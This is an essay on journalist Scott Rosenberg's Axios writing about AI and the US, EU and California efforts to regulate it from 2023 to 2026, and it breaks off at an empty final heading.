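# Scott Rosenberg's Axios analysis of AI regulation

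## Rosenberg's work at Axios and his outlook on AI

Scott Rosenberg (born 1959) is an American journalist, editor and author who ran technology coverage at Axios, a US news site, from March 2018 until late 2025. During those years OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the US government made its first serious attempts to regulate artificial intelligence. Rosenberg wrote more than 600 articles for the site and edited colleagues' work, including issues of the newsletter Axios AI+.

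Rosenberg started out at the San Francisco Examiner and in 1995 co-founded Salon, one of the first online magazines, where he was technology editor and later managing editor, as he recounts in *About Scott Rosenberg and this blog*. His book *Dreaming in Code* (2007) is about the troubles of software development, and *Say Everything* (2009) is a history of blogging. Before Axios, he worked at Grist, an environmental news site, and at Backchannel, a technology magazine.

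Rosenberg announced his departure from Axios in *Well, hello. It's been a while* (2025), a December 1 post on his blog, Wordyard. He said he left mostly because he was exhausted and wanted to get away from the daily news cycle. Axios still credited him as a newsletter editor when Nvidia announced its plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in September 2025, so he left sometime that autumn. An Axios author page (2026) still listed him in the job in February 2026, but it is out of date.

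### The Axios format

Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei, both founders of the political news site Politico, launched Axios in 2017 for readers with little time. They called the house style "smart brevity". A story opens with a headline, a picture and a couple of short paragraphs, then continues in bullet points under bold labels. "Why it matters" introduces the significance of the news, "Between the lines" an interpretation, "The other side" an objection and "The bottom line" a conclusion. Granger (2022) reported in *How Axios is reinventing text journalism with smart brevity* that, according to the company's own research, readers spend an average of 26 seconds on an article.

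Axios has no opinion section. VandeHei, its chief executive, explained in *Axios coverage in Trump era* (2025) that readers get confused when one institution publishes both opinion and serious news, and he promised coverage as unemotional as a doctor's. But the Axios format still leaves room for judgment, because a reporter has to decide what matters when writing "Why it matters", and "The bottom line" is often a verdict. Rosenberg's opinions on AI therefore appear alongside the facts he reports, in the same typeface and at the same length.

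Some journalists thought the format led to bad analysis. Lyz Lenz wrote in the *Columbia Journalism Review* that the labels flattened nuance "in favor of sounding smart at a cocktail party". She cited an Axios newsletter on the financial crisis that attributed young adults' reluctance to buy houses and cars to financial anxiety and the arrival of the iPhone, without mentioning their lower pay, debts or health care.

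Rosenberg discussed the format in February 2020 on the podcast The Business of Content. Its host, Simon Owens, asked whether another of the labels, "Be smart", was patronizing. According to the highlights Owens published in *How Axios tries to create truly differentiated content*, Rosenberg replied that the technology desk was connecting the industry on the West Coast with policy circles in Washington, and explaining each to the other. People in Silicon Valley might need an explanation of how the Federal Communications Commission works that Washington readers would find obvious, and the reverse happened with technical matters. He admitted that the desk sometimes misjudged how much to explain, but said he would rather explain too much, since journalists too often write for one another. Both groups of readers need such explanations when the subject is AI regulation.

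An issue of AI+ usually contains several items by different people, and Rosenberg's part in it varies. In the December 20, 2023 issue, the lead item, *AI's colossal puppet show* (2023), has the line "Axios' Scott Rosenberg writes". Ashley Gold and Maria Curi have the byline on the second item, about a series of Senate forums on AI. A note at the end credits Rosenberg and Megan Morrone with editing the whole issue. The lead item is evidence of Rosenberg's views, but the second is evidence only of what Gold and Curi reported, since an editor may approve a colleague's article without agreeing with it.

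It is unclear whether Rosenberg wrote Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025). The article mocks AI companies for promising human-level AI within a few years, a date near enough to tempt people and far enough away for them to forget. Rosenberg made much the same joke on his blog the next year, but the newsletter in which Axios ran the piece credits him only as one of its editors.

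### Skepticism about generative AI

On July 24, 2026, some months after he left Axios, Rosenberg described his general position in *Glaze builds an archive* (2026), another post on Wordyard. He had been largely skeptical of generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) since ChatGPT appeared. The industry's forecasts annoyed him most. He wrote that the industry is always two years away from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, or from "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. He compared this to how Elon Musk makes promises.

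The post is mainly about how Rosenberg succeeded in using AI to archive his Axios articles, though. He wanted a copy of them on his own computer, and the site displays them only five at a time. Starting in 2023, he repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Claude and other tools to write a program that would collect them. For a long time, he wrote, they "failed miserably". Later they could write the code, but he would still have had to set up a programming environment and debug the code himself, which defeated the purpose. In 2026 he tried Glaze, an AI tool that builds apps for Mac computers. It produced a first version in 20 minutes, with mistakes that made it useless, and fixed them one at a time as he reported them. After about an hour of these corrections, he had his archive.

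Rosenberg, a skeptic, judges AI by what an ordinary user can get done with it, and he rudely discounts benchmark scores. This is a sensible guard against marketing, but a person who judges AI by one household task will notice progress only when a product for that task arrives, and may miss several years of improvement in laboratories and professional work. Rosenberg noticed some of that improvement, since he says the tools kept getting better.

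He also saw a policy problem in how he had collected the articles. He had to help Glaze get around Axios's safeguards, and he ticked the box that asks visitors to confirm they are human himself. An AI developer taking Axios's articles for training without permission would use the same method. Rosenberg thought authors should be able to archive their own work, but he could not say where human-speed reading ends and machine-speed copying begins. He expected questions of copyright, payment and authorship to take many more hours to settle than the new apps save.

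### Whom the software serves

Rosenberg was suspicious of the industry before ChatGPT existed. In June 2016 he gave a short talk on the "fiduciary responsibilities" of software agents at Botness, a conference on chatbots. A fiduciary has a duty to act in another person's interest, as a lawyer does for a client. In a post that September, Rosenberg wrote that people had once imagined intelligent agents would represent the user, but the chatbots then arriving represented somebody else, usually a large company. He called this a problem but did not propose a remedy in the post.

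Rosenberg's 2017 work for Backchannel shows the same attitude. He warned readers to choose a digital assistant carefully because it would be hard to get rid of, and described the typical Silicon Valley founder as ill-equipped for complicated political and social problems. In an article on Google's project to scan the world's books, he found that the company's first "moonshot" had turned out far more mundane than anyone expected. Given this record, he was unlikely to take AI companies' word about the benefits or dangers of their products.

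In *AI's colossal puppet show*, Rosenberg asked everyone who works with AI or writes about it to stop using phrases such as "AI did this". He argued that AI is a tool with only the abilities and goals that people give it, and he wanted readers to picture a large puppet instead of a robot. People readily see a mind in anything that talks, a habit known as the Eliza effect after a 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist and got users to confide in it. ChatGPT then exposed millions of people to a much more fluent chatbot. The more they believe that the software acts independently, the more easily the people who designed and directed it can escape blame. Rosenberg thought AI companies also benefit because a machine that seems to have a mind of its own distracts the public from how poorly its makers understand it.

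His main example was the coming election year. Facebook was filling up with AI-generated pictures of dogs carved from wood, and he asked readers to imagine a political campaign using the same method. He wrote that in every instance a person was using AI to flood the site, so it would be wrong to say that AI was doing it.

Rosenberg noticed that the puppet argument sounds like "guns don't kill people, people kill people", a slogan of gun control opponents, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Guns and AI both speed up harm that people are already inclined to do, and society has a legitimate interest in limiting that harm. The puppet argument is therefore not a reason to oppose regulation. It implies that lawmakers should focus on the people who build and use the software rather than on the software itself.

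Rosenberg grants that the puppet's strings are not always visible, and that developers themselves cannot always connect what they intended with what the system does. This partly concedes a problem with his claim that AI has no goals except those people give it. Sometimes a person chooses a goal and the software carries it out, but at other times training produces behavior that nobody chose, even though people built the system. His point about blame still holds, since the law can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defect it did not intend. His claim about goals is much weaker, and it bears on whether advanced AI could escape human control. The article leaves this worry out. Its one bullet under "The other side" describes enthusiasts who think that any delay in developing AI is foolish or even criminal.

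He had said something similar before ChatGPT existed. In Axios' *Demystifying AI* (2022), colleagues quoted him as saying that AI would always be a tool, though one able to operate so independently that people might understandably think it autonomous. He said people would still judge which of its suggestions were good for the foreseeable future. He also held that the machine-learning systems of the day could not be sentient, because they had no bodies or senses from which to form a sense of self. Some philosophers would dispute that a mind needs a body, but his case for holding companies responsible does not depend on that premise.

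Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), a February column by Rosenberg's colleagues, directly addressed the possibility of catastrophe. It contrasted the fears of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had worked at Google, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, with the optimism of the investor Marc Andreessen. Amodei put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Both camps assume that AI is enormously powerful. The column called this "probably true" but cited Rosenberg's observation that it is also a "self-serving view", because it puts these people's work at the center of the universe. This doesn't settle whether their claims are right, but it is a reason to check them, especially when the person making them is raising billions of dollars rather than someone who has left the industry.

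### Forecasts of self-improving AI

Less than two weeks after Rosenberg's post joking about the two-year horizon, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading figures in the industry believed machines were beginning to accelerate their own development. These people had an interest in making such a claim, and Rosenberg had learned to distrust claims of this sort. His former colleagues qualified it with an "if".

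Some of the forecasts that Axios mocked in February 2025 had not yet come due, so it was premature to complain that the promised date never arrives. In January 2025, Amodei had said that models would become better than people at almost everything over the next two or three years, a period that runs to the start of 2028. Rosenberg's distrust of forecasters who have a stake in the outcome remains reasonable, but it is a poor guide to how soon lawmakers need to act.

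### Terms used in AI regulation

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To cover only these models, lawmakers can set a *compute threshold*, so that a rule applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. California's SB 1047 used such a threshold, which Axios' *Industry brawls with lawmakers over California AI safety bill* (2024) described as very high.

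An *executive order* is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. A later president can revoke it without Congress, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. A president still needs Congress for money, and in December 2023 Gold and Curi reported that Congress had not yet funded the work Biden's order required. *Preemption* occurs when federal law overrides state law. It became a central issue in AI policy because states were writing AI bills while Congress was deadlocked.

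## Rosenberg on the first attempts to regulate AI, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 and 2024, AI companies asked Congress for regulation, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, the European Union agreed on its AI Act, and California's legislature passed a safety bill that the governor vetoed. Rosenberg has no known signed article on any of them, although one may exist. His colleagues Ryan Heath, Ashley Gold and Maria Curi covered many of these events, and he edited some of their work.

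*AI's colossal puppet show* is Rosenberg's closest known statement on AI law from those years. It argues that people are responsible for what AI does and that society may limit the harm. He did not apply this argument to a particular law. He also left open whether the law should bind the people who build a model, the people who use it, or both, which lawmakers had to settle.

### The companies' requests

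Early in 2023, Axios expected little restraint from the industry and little action from the government. On January 31, it warned that competition could override companies' promises to release AI responsibly. Many observers believed that Google and Meta had tools as good as ChatGPT but had held them back for fear of causing offense or incurring liability, and ChatGPT's success gave both companies a reason to release them. Two months later, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. In its March 30 newsletter, Axios judged a voluntary pause extremely unlikely because startups and their investors compete too hard to coordinate. It considered government action no more likely. Neither article names its author, though Rosenberg helped edit the January issue.

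On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee opened a hearing on AI with a warning about technology outpacing regulation, in what sounded like Senator Richard Blumenthal's voice. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Blumenthal then said that ChatGPT had written the words and voice-cloning software had produced the audio.

The main witness was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Heath and Gold reported in Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) that he wanted independent audits, tests of potentially dangerous models before release, and a new agency to license any project above a certain capability threshold. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred that existing agencies regulate the riskiest uses of AI. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, wanted safety trials like those for prescription drugs. All three witnesses supported international bodies to set standards and monitor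 AI, and Altman offered the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

Altman and Montgomery disagreed about what the law should regulate. Altman's license for powerful models would apply to the developer before anyone had used the model, while Montgomery's rules for uses such as hiring or lending would apply to whoever used AI that way. Altman's plan was also difficult in practice because a developer does not know exactly what a model can do until after training it. Lawmakers later used the amount of computation as a substitute for ability, because a developer can calculate it in advance.

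Heath and Gold wrote that AI was more likely to cause harm in the near term than Congress was to prevent it, because Congress had not managed to pass a national privacy law even though much of the industry supported one in principle. They also reported that some in the industry feared regulation would entrench the leading companies of the time, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue than a startup can.

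Altman's later conduct gave critics more reason for suspicion. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, he warned nine days after the hearing that OpenAI would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned law, and Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called this blackmail. In May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate with other technology executives. Gold reported for Axios that this time they asked for minimal regulation and as much government support as possible against China. By July 2026, Altman had returned to the idea of an international body. He proposed a forum led by the United States that would certify countries and companies and give those that complied access to frontier models and markets. Axios again reported fears that the biggest companies would benefit most.

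Altman could consistently support a license for a few frontier models and oppose a broad European law, so the 2023 threat alone does not prove that his request was insincere. The 2025 testimony is harder to reconcile with that request. Still, a test that catches a dangerous model protects the public even if the company that asked for the test also profits. Lawmakers can reduce the advantage to large companies by exempting small developers, as most of the later measures tried to do.

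### Congress's bills and forums

By the time Altman testified, members of Congress had plenty of proposals, many of them modest. On the day of the hearing, Axios described a bill by Senator Michael Bennet to create a task force on responsible AI use and another by Senators Gary Peters and Mike Braun to train federal managers. Representative Ted Lieu had suggested a federal agency to govern the use of AI.

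Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, then tried to build agreement that autumn through nine closed-door meetings called the AI Insight Forums. They covered topics from copyright and jobs to national security and doomsday scenarios. Gold and Curi reviewed the results in the same Axios newsletter that carried Rosenberg's puppet article. Participants said the meetings added momentum and brought together groups that rarely met. But Laura MacCleery of the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, who attended the first forum, complained that the meetings had produced little but talk.

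Gold and Curi predicted that committees would fight over who got to write the legislation. They also asked whether Congress was "dancing to Sam Altman's tune". A forum on doomsday scenarios could feed the distraction Rosenberg complained of in his own article, but a senator could also use it to ask why developers don't understand their own products.

### Biden's order

Biden signed his executive order on October 30, 2023. Its strictest provision applied to developers of models that posed serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. Curi and Gold reported for Axios that day that these developers would have to notify the government when training such a model and share safety test results before releasing it. The tests were "red-team" exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The administration made reporting compulsory under the Defense Production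 Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense.

The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Heath wrote in the November 1 issue of Axios AI+ that, according to experts, this excluded nearly every AI service then available. The order did not create the kind of licensing system Altman wanted, ban the riskiest uses, or require developers to disclose their training data or the size of their models. It was unclear what the government could do if it disliked a test result.

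The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the order went much too far. Its *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* objected to more than 100 pages of "sprawling directives to over a dozen agencies". The word "cage" doesn't fit the testing rule, which forced companies to report but gave nobody clear power to stop a release. R Street had a better case about the rest of the order. Dozens of instructions to agencies can grow into rules that no legislature voted on, and a small company may struggle to find out which ones apply to it.

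Other critics thought red teaming was the wrong tool for the government to choose. Brian J. Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, told Axios's Sam Sabin that the enthusiasm for it had pushed aside other kinds of accountability, such as assessments of how an algorithm affects the people subject to it. Red-team tests also do little about Rosenberg's complaint that developers cannot explain how their tools arrive at answers, because a tester can find that a model gives dangerous instructions without learning why. The order did put the duty on named companies, however, which fits Rosenberg's view that people should answer for the software they build.

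Heath ended the November 1 article by predicting that Biden's order would likely be "the only AI law of the land" for a long time, unless Congress could unite, perhaps on a narrow problem such as AI in elections. Rosenberg only edited the newsletter, with Megan Morrone.

### The EU AI Act

European negotiators agreed on the AI Act on December 8, 2023. Gold again wrote the Axios column on it, reporting that industry groups were wary and that the law would influence how companies behaved far outside Europe.

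The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some outright, including social credit scoring and predictive policing aimed at individuals, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29* explained after the deal. High-risk uses such as hiring and credit pricing are legal, but companies must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. For chatbots, the main duty is to tell people they are talking to a machine. Most other uses carry no new obligations.

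This system works badly for general-purpose models, because the same model can write a poem or screen a job applicant. A developer who sells such a model to thousands of businesses cannot foresee every use, and some AI startups lobbied against regulating these models at all. Their best argument is that the risk comes from how a model is used, so the business that chooses the use should have the legal duties. But a small business that rents a model cannot inspect its training or fix a dangerous flaw, whereas the developer can. The negotiators therefore gave developers duties too, with heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold.

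Developers of those models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warned that the duty depends on one definition and that its scope is uncertain. Under a narrow reading, regulators could miss incidents they need to know about. The institute favored a reading based on the rule's purpose, along with stronger incentives for companies to report voluntarily.

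Heath had correctly written in November 2023 that the European rules would not take effect until 2025. The bans began to apply in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August.

The Act fits Rosenberg's puppet argument better than Biden's order does, because it gives duties to both the company that builds a hiring tool and the employer who uses it, so neither can simply blame the AI. This is an inference from his principle, however, and a person could accept the principle and still find the Act too costly or too complicated.

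### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in 2024, while Congress was still discussing regulation. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent catastrophes. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, and automated crime. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

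Wiener and his allies wanted to impose binding duties on companies before anything went wrong. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, told Axios that companies opposed the bill because they did not want to be held responsible for harm their models caused. The case for early duties is strongest for the disasters Wiener had in mind, such as a biological attack, because a lawsuit cannot undo the harm and the damage may exceed everything the company owns. Fortune reported that Wiener also called the bill "light-touch" because many developers, including OpenAI, had already voluntarily promised to take similar precautions.

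Pressure from the industry weakened the bill considerably during the summer. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* listed the changes on August 28:

- Lawmakers removed the criminal penalties and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division.
- The attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties until harm had occurred, though the Los Angeles Times' account of the final bill also mentions liability for imminent threats to public safety.
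- Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. A careful company can meet the new standard even if its model later causes a disaster.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model did not count as a developer, so liability stayed with the company that first built it. This protected small open-source projects.

After these amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, noted this in *In Support of SB 1047*, where he broke with his former employer and backed the bill. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also supported it.

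OpenAI opposed the California bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill could stifle innovation and drive businesses out of the state. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California urged a veto, as did the Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition. A national rule has advantages because a model released in California is available everywhere, and conflicting state laws would force developers to satisfy the strictest one or prepare several versions. But Congress had passed no such rule. Wiener said he would support a strong federal law that overrode California's, which answered much of the objection. When OpenAI's chief executive appeared before the Senate the next May, he asked for minimal federal regulation too.

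Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large and expensive models. He also complained, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), that the bill ignored whether a system operated in high-risk settings or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even basic functions of a large model. Both objections were to using size to measure danger. Supporters could reply that only the largest models were likely to have dangerous new abilities, and that a safety plan covers the whole model because nobody knows beforehand which function someone will misuse. Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California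 AI bill* (2024).

Rosenberg's puppet argument does not settle this dispute. He wrote that specific people design and direct AI, which fits Wiener's duties for developers, and that people use AI to tell lies, which fits Newsom's concern with how a system is used.

### State and federal law since the veto

Heath's forecast was half right. Congress has passed no general law on AI, although the Take It Down Act of 2025, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, fits his exception for narrow problems. But Trump revoked Biden's order less than 15 months after it was issued, as Heath had warned a later administration could.

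States then passed their own laws. In September 2025, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require them to be able to shut a model down. New York enacted its own frontier model law that December. Illinois went further and required annual outside audits, according to Brookings. Such audits were one of Altman's three requests in 2023.

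In June 2026, Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* reported that Congress was on track to fail to regulate AI, as it had with earlier technologies. A proposal published by Brookings would have Congress require a license for every frontier model, much as Altman had asked in 2023. Approved independent agencies would audit the models against standards from a neutral technical body. An audit would count as approved after a set time, so a slow regulator could not delay a release indefinitely.

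## Rosenberg on Trump's reversal of AI policy

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, his administration replaced much of Biden's AI policy with one meant to speed up development. Rosenberg's one known signed article on this change, though there may be others, is Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*, published on July 27, 2025, four days after Trump released his AI Action Plan. Rosenberg argued that the United States was in a race with China that had no clear prize or finish line, and that the calls to win it came largely from the AI industry.

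### From safety to speed

The morning after the election, Axios' *Young AI just got a ticket to run wild* (2024) compared AI to a child who would now grow up in a permissive household. It predicted that the federal government would not limit AI, because Republicans traditionally dislike regulation and Trump's supporters believe that technology companies censor conservatives. It is unclear who wrote the article, but Rosenberg and Megan Morrone edited the newsletter in which it ran.

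A second item in that newsletter forecast Trump's technology policy. Axios expected talk of safety to give way to deregulation and competition with China, and expected policy to depend less on Trump's stated positions than on who influenced him. It thought repealing Biden's order would make little difference because agencies were already well into the work, but Trump could still exempt developers of powerful models from reporting to the government.

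Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, and signed a replacement three days later. The new order imposed no duties on developers. It directed agencies to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and it called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). The officials responsible included Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and David Sacks, his "AI and crypto czar", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* (2025). By late April, no other area of technology policy had changed as much, according to Axios' *Trump's first 100 days of tech and AI policy* (2025).

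The White House released the AI Action Plan on July 23. It contains over 90 federal actions to promote innovation, build infrastructure and strengthen the country's position abroad, according to the announcement, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump signed three executive orders to support the plan, one to speed up permits for power plants and data centers, one to promote exports of American technology, and one to keep "woke" AI out of the federal government. The week before the release, people briefed on the plan had told Axios that it was largely about communicating a hands-off approach.

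Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about*, published on July 24, said that the plan mostly gave companies a green light and did not address concerns such as model safety and job losses. That was a little unfair about safety, since the plan called for research into how models work and government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. But it did not require developers to submit models for evaluation.

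### The race with China

Trump announced the plan at an event called "Winning the AI Race". Supporters of the race argue that the winner will set the technology's standards and be first to build "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people. They also say the world must choose between American AI with democratic values and Chinese AI controlled by the Communist Party.

Rosenberg replied that the last such race to change the world was the Manhattan Project, in which the United States beat Nazi Germany to the atomic bomb. He described the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union that followed as a decades-long stalemate that cost fortunes and nearly ended in catastrophe more than once. In the space race, the Soviets put the first person in space and the Americans reached the moon, and then both countries gave up on going farther for decades. He thought the AI race was even harder to score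 because no two companies or experts define "smart" the same way. China was catching up, but he considered this largely meaningless because innovations spread so quickly through the industry.

The Manhattan Project is a problem for his argument because it was a race with a real prize. People who expect superintelligence think AI is that kind of race, and Rosenberg does not explain why it would be more like the race to the moon. He also overlooks that hardware is harder to copy than ideas. A Chinese laboratory can copy a published method within months, but China cannot build factories for the most advanced chips nearly as fast, so an American lead in chips could last even if a lead in research does not. Rosenberg quotes Amodei calling the Chinese company DeepSeek "beholden to an authoritarian government", a remark Amodei made while arguing for controls on chip exports to China.

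Rosenberg's point about the finish line is more convincing. If the government puts off safety rules until it has won, it needs a way to know when that has happened, and nobody in the article offers one.

Rosenberg wrote that the industry had "a direct line to the White House" through Sacks, a venture capitalist. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly said in Tech Policy Press' *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends* that Trump's policies had put the technology industry at the center of the White House from the first day. That December, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen wrote for Axios that Trump was staking his presidency on expanding AI quickly and with little regulation, and that no other issue came close to his alliance with the companies building it.

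But the industry disagreed about how to beat China. Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia, which designs them, wanted to sell them there.

### The order on "woke AI"

Rosenberg ended his article by objecting to the claim that American AI is freer. He wrote that many Americans saw their own government as increasingly authoritarian and that Trump was now "dictating the political slant of AI products", which made American AI harder to sell as the free alternative.

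He was referring to the third of the July orders, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if the models are truthful and show "ideological neutrality". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of "ideological dogma".

The July 24 article called this requirement "a time bomb for tech companies". I found no byline for the article, so it is unclear whether Rosenberg wrote it. It asks who decides what counts as an acceptable answer, and predicts that governments around the world could start requiring AI to follow their own political lines, putting companies in endless conflict with rulers who want to promote an agenda or suppress dissent. As an early sign, it mentions Missouri's attorney general, who had gone after chatbots that gave answers critical of Trump.

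The order applies only to federal purchases, but its effects could be much wider. Axios (2025) pointed out when Trump signed the order that the government is the technology industry's biggest customer. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer might adjust one model for everybody rather than maintain a separate version for the government.

The administration had a real example of the problem it wanted to fix. In *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*, O'Brien and Swenson (2025) traced Sacks's campaign against "woke AI" to the image generator Google released in early 2024. When users asked for pictures of America's founding fathers, it showed some of them as Black, Latino or Native American. Google had tried to make its pictures more diverse and ended up falsifying history. Under the order, the government should be hesitant to regulate models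 sold to private customers, but is obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Any customer may specify what it wants to buy. A company can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions it gives its model, without changing the model.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could "weaponize for its own ideological ends". Travis Hall of CDT said in Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* that the order requires the administration's own bias in the name of neutrality. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* called this "coerced ideological compliance" rather than deregulation, and predicted that small developers would suffer most.

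The administration's case is strong on matters of fact, such as what George Washington looked like, because anyone can check them. It is much weaker on disputed political questions. An official has to judge whether an answer about affirmative action is neutral, and the order already calls one side's beliefs dogma. Developers cannot avoid this problem by leaving values out because, as the article on the morning after the election observed, every model has biases from its training data and from the rules its makers impose. Disclosure is the best part of the order because it lets customers see those rules without an official deciding which are neutral.

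The prediction about other governments is harder to assess. China has required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, so authoritarian governments did not need Trump's example. Rosenberg's narrower claim, that the order makes American AI harder to sell as free, doesn't depend on anyone copying the order. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports much talk at the June 2026 G7 summit of "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American companies. But foreign leaders also knew they could not ignore the best models. Their concern was dependence in general, which is only weak evidence that the politics of chatbots had put them off.

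### The fight over state laws

Rosenberg has no known signed article on the state-law moratorium, which Congress debated in the months before his article on China. The House version, part of the 2025 budget bill, would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, considered supporting a compromise but then turned against it. She said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", StateScoop reported. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

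Supporters of preemption wanted one national rule, as OpenAI had when it opposed SB 1047. At the July event, Trump told technology executives that no state should be allowed to set standards so high that they hold back the whole industry. The Washington Examiner's *Two cheers for Trump's AI action plan* used SB 1047 as its example. California came within one signature of enacting the bill, which the newspaper believed would have stifled AI where much of it is built. The newspaper wrote that "federal relief is highly welcome" when Governor Newsom is the last line of defense.

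Opponents reply that Congress would be removing the only rules that exist. A federal standard could replace state laws on matters such as chatbots for children or discrimination in hiring, but the moratorium did not include one. Blackburn objected on these grounds. The burden of conflicting state laws is a much better argument for passing a national law than for going ten years without any. Congress could also preempt state rules on how developers build and test frontier models, since it is hard to make a different model for each state, and leave states to regulate how local employers and landlords use AI.

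The administration then tried other methods, telling agencies in its Action Plan to consider a state's AI laws when giving out discretionary funds. Hall thought this was less clear than the moratorium, and in that way worse, because any grant program could now be reviewed and revoked under an arbitrary standard. Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025) also warned in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* that the plan could undermine state laws.

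In late 2025, the White House and the industry pressed Congress to put preemption in the annual defense bill, and Congress refused again. Trump responded on December 11 with an executive order against what it calls the "most onerous and excessive" state laws. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) quoted former Trump adviser Steve Bannon as saying that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the legislation still mattered. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations that included limits on the states. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) described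 passing anything like them as incredibly hard, even with Republicans in control.

These events partly support what Rosenberg wrote about the industry's influence. Trump kept pursuing one of the industry's main goals after Congress had refused it twice. But the industry had direct access to the White House, not Congress, where members of his own party helped defeat him.

### Whether the companies meant it in 2023

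By then the companies had changed their position. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Altman asked the Senate for regulation. Two years later, Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to make developers vet their systems before releasing them. *A live look at the Senate AI hearing* reports that when asked about having a federal agency set standards, he said, "I don't think we need it". He supported "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which the post interpreted as no regulation at all. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, called the change an about-face in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025).

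The Trump administration also doubted that the companies had been sincere, but drew a different conclusion. Vice President JD Vance suggested in early 2025 that companies asking for regulation might only want to crush future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Sacks describing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

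Yet if Altman had wanted licenses mainly to keep out competitors, he had good reason to keep asking for them in 2025, when OpenAI had more to protect. He may have expected regulation in 2023 and wanted to help write it, then lost interest when a friendly administration offered none. Or he may have taken the danger seriously but come to worry more about falling behind China. His public statements aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

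The companies changed in different ways. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium and asked for a federal rule requiring developers to disclose how they test for dangers. Anthropic had commercial interests, but it was asking for a rule that would bind itself when it could have kept quiet. Much of the industry went the other way. Axios (2026) reported that by January 2026, a political fund called Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million to influence the midterm elections and federal AI policy, while companies sought a single federal standard that suited them.

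### Federal intervention in 2026

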